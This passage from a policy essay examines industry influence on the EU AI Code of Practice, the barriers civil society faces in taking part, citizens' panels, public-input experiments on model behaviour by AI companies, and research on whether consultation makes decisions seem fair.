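Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for the change on discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that they had coordinated. They probably did in some form, though a trade association could have given both companies the same text.

It is harder to show that their request caused the change. The AI Act limits "systemic risk" to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much smaller models have also produced discriminatory results, so the chairs may have had a legal reason to move discrimination off the list. American pressure may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that European lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the Commission would weaken the rules under lobbying from American technology companies and pressure from the Trump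 administration.

The third draft angered many of the people the process was meant to include. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) objected that measures against child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent had become voluntary. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, and other members expressed "grave concern" in a letter to the Commission, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). De La Feld's *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (2025) reported that Reporters Without Borders left the process, complaining of industry's "exorbitant weight".

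The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. Shortly before, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) had accused the Commission in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* of giving a few leading American companies privileged access at the end of the drafting. Oueslati also co-wrote the paper by Gardhouse and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent sources.

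The final code had 40 measures. Civil society groups acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied, while some technology companies complained that it went beyond the AI Act. Discrimination did not return to the list of risks that every developer of the most advanced models must assess. More than twenty developers have signed the code, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

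In the ladder's terms, nearly all of the thousand participants were consulted. The chairs decided what to write, and the Commission and the member states decided whether the result was adequate. Each developer could then refuse to sign, and one civil society representative said that if the companies didn't sign, the code was "going to be a joke". The threat of refusal gave developers leverage that a writers' association didn't have, though not a full veto, because the AI Act would still apply.

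The other participants may have prevented a weaker code, but it is difficult to say how much they achieved, because nobody can compare the code with the one the chairs would have written without them. Wide participation also didn't settle whether the code matches the law. A member of the European Parliament complained of possible discrepancies, and the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes how the Ombudswoman then asked the Commission for an explanation. One subject of that inquiry is how companies report energy consumption, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

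### Who can afford to take part

Many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the whole European process, and they faced short deadlines and got little notice of new drafts. An employee of one non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the big technology companies had more policy staff than all civil society organisations combined. Companies have a similar advantage in numbers on JTC 21.

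Paying people to take part would help. ANSI has a Consumer Participation Fund but doesn't require the organisations it accredits to offer money of their own (ANSI, 2025). Ten full-time experts at a hypothetical $200,000 each would cost the Standards Authority $2 million a year, which is two-thirds of the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue but very little for the Authority's founders. The founders shouldn't choose the experts or be able to cut their pay, because that would give the experts a reason to agree with them. A public agency or a university could hold the money and appoint the experts for fixed terms.

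Money can't immediately make up for a lack of expertise. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) observes that the people who know the technology best often have interests that differ from the public's, while those best placed to represent the public tend to lack technical knowledge. The paper concludes that private standards are the best available choice for AI, although it admits that industry can capture them. It also warns against rejecting an arrangement for falling short of an ideal that no real institution could meet.

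A safety standard usually involves both technical questions and value judgments. An engineer is the right person to ask whether a test reliably measures a model's skill at designing pathogens. But a nurse or a retired teacher has as much right as anybody at Google to say how much of that skill the public should tolerate in return for better medical research. A standards body could give the technical questions to specialists and the value judgments to a wider group.

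Mueller and Yoo also point out that democratic accountability often slows decisions, which is a serious objection when developers release new models every few months. The European code took about nine months from the opening meeting to publication. That is slow for the AI industry but fast for formal standardisation, which Gardhouse and colleagues say was poorly suited to the Act's short timetable. JTC 21, where industry has far more weight, has taken much longer. In an emergency, a standards body could adopt a temporary rule at once and let it expire unless a full vote confirmed it.

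Independent chairs are another safeguard against the influence of the largest companies. The Irish government, for example, appointed a Supreme Court judge to chair its Citizens' Assembly in 2016. But Europe's code shows that independent chairs can still hear one side more often and depend on others to process what participants send in. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the three organisations that supported the drafting of the code reviewed or summarised written submissions.

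All three had ties to model developers. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, and the think tank CEPS had Google and Meta among its corporate members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that campaign groups were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman. An expert on public management told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest. Still, the chairs would have been safer with a summary written by people without such ties.

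A body run by American closed-model companies would also leave out the developers and countries with the most to lose. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish open-weight models, so a rule about open release would affect them directly. The US government is unlikely to let Chinese engineers join discussions of how to get weapons recipes out of a model. The Authority could limit such testing to a small group with security clearance and open its debates on definitions, reporting and thresholds to everyone. Foreign developers might still refuse to follow rules they had only partly helped to write, but they would know the reasons for them.

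Groups that suspect a consultation is only for show face a difficult choice between staying and leaving. One participant in the European process said that staying allowed the Commission to claim their approval, while leaving might produce an even weaker text. A standards body could make the choice easier by keeping a list of the outside proposals that changed the draft. If the list were still empty after a year, groups would have good reason to leave.

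### Citizens' panels

Organised groups don't represent everybody, so a standards body could instead ask ordinary people chosen by lot. The organisers of a citizens' panel usually send invitations to thousands of random addresses, then draw lots among those who accept to form a group that resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. The members, who are normally paid, hear from experts, talk in small groups and agree on recommendations. A company can't pack such a panel as it can an open meeting, because it doesn't know in advance who will be chosen.

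Ireland's assembly had 99 citizens besides the judge. In 2017 it recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on most abortions. Parliament put the question to a referendum the next year, and 66% voted to remove the ban. The assembly made a recommendation on a divisive question, but the public made the decision.

Belgium applied the method to AI in 2024, when it held the rotating presidency of the EU Council. Sixty randomly chosen residents met over several weekends and presented their views on how Europe should handle AI, but they had no power to change a law.

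The people who choose a panel's experts and write its question can influence the result, so a panel that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic organised for themselves would convince few critics. A panel also can't meet every time a committee revises a technical test, so it is better suited to lasting questions, such as which risks a safety standard should cover.

### Public input on how models behave

AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave, but not who should write the safety rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to write a "constitution" with public help, meaning a list of principles that developers use to train a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes the experiment.

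About 1,000 American adults used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements by others and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software grouped participants by their votes, and the researchers looked for statements that the different groups supported. Divisive statements, such as those that ranked individual liberty above the common good or the reverse, did not go into the constitution.

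The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two overlapped by roughly half, and the public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The models did about equally well at language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. But the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

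The public had less control than this suggests. The researchers chose the participants, removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, and rewrote the rest as training instructions. They acknowledged making many subjective choices. Anthropic didn't turn the model trained on the public's statements into a product, though in 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. Anthropic's own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

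In August 2025 OpenAI reported a similar exercise in *Collective alignment*. More than 1,000 people from various countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The participants largely agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and declined or postponed other changes. For example, it chose not to relax its limits on political messages tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of mass manipulation.

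OpenAI may well have been right about that. A thousand people spread around the world can't speak for any one country, and a company shouldn't adopt a dangerous rule just because a survey favoured it. But OpenAI still chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which ones to follow, so the exercise was a consultation, like Anthropic's experiment.

Meta's forum gave participants more chance to think. In 2023 the company and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, discussed AI chatbots in small groups and questioned experts, and the organisers surveyed them before and after. Meta again kept the final decision. In 2025 the lab announced a joint forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta and Cohere, so competitors can evidently consult the public together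 without first forming a standards body.

None of these projects gave the public a say in whether a company should release a model, how much risk was acceptable or who should test for it. Their organisers showed that it is fairly cheap to find out what a thousand people think. They did much less to answer Abiri's complaint that no political community authorised the companies to make such rules.

### Does a voice make a bad result easier to accept?

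Psychologists have long found that people judge a decision partly by whether they had a chance to speak. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave students a task with a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some could give it only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and the rest had no say. The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late thought it fairer than those who had no say did.

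That is mildly alarming. A company could hold a consultation it meant to ignore and still look fairer to the people it consulted.

In an experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken, 49 Indonesian villages chose local projects, such as roads or wells, either at the usual meetings or by a direct vote. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010) reports that the villages chose similar projects either way, but people were much more satisfied after a vote. The voters had real power, so the result supports giving people a vote more than it supports asking for their comments.

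Most people will never sit on an AI committee, so it matters how a process looks from outside. *Voice in Political Decision-Making* (Terwel, Harinck and colleagues, 2010) reports three experiments in which students read about a decision others had made on storing carbon dioxide underground. The students trusted the decision-maker more, and accepted the decision more readily, when different interest groups had an equal chance to speak than when no group did. They also preferred equal treatment to a process in which only one kind of group was heard. If AI is similar, a standards body that listens mainly to developers would lose trust even among people who never wanted to take part.

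The effect has limits. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) found that people's acceptance of a decision depended considerably more on whether they liked the outcome than on how the decision was made. A developer whose model failed the Authority's test would probably be angry even after a completely fair hearing.

Giving people a voice can also make things worse. In *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity* (1979), Folger, Rosenfield and colleagues found that people who had been able to speak, got an unfair result anyway and then learned that someone else also thought it unfair were less satisfied than people who had had no voice. Stacy Ulbig's survey study *Voice Is Not Enough* (2008) similarly found that feeling heard but without influence could be associated with less trust than not feeling heard.

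The experiments' results may differ because Lind's students had little reason to expect influence and nobody to share their impressions with. Campaign groups more closely resemble the people in the 1979 experiment because they talk to one another and soon learn that others feel cheated. After the third draft of Europe's code, the European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the process flawed and favourable to the AI industry.

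France's citizens' convention on climate is an even clearer warning. In 2019 President Macron convened 150 randomly chosen citizens to propose climate policies and promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. They worked for about nine months and produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, and the government later weakened or dropped others. At their last meeting, in 2021, the members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

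The French government did adopt some of the proposals, which might have pleased a panel that had expected only a reply. If the Standards Authority convenes a panel, it should say beforehand which decisions are open and promise to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date. It should not promise to adopt every recommendation unless its founders have already agreed to accept ones they oppose.
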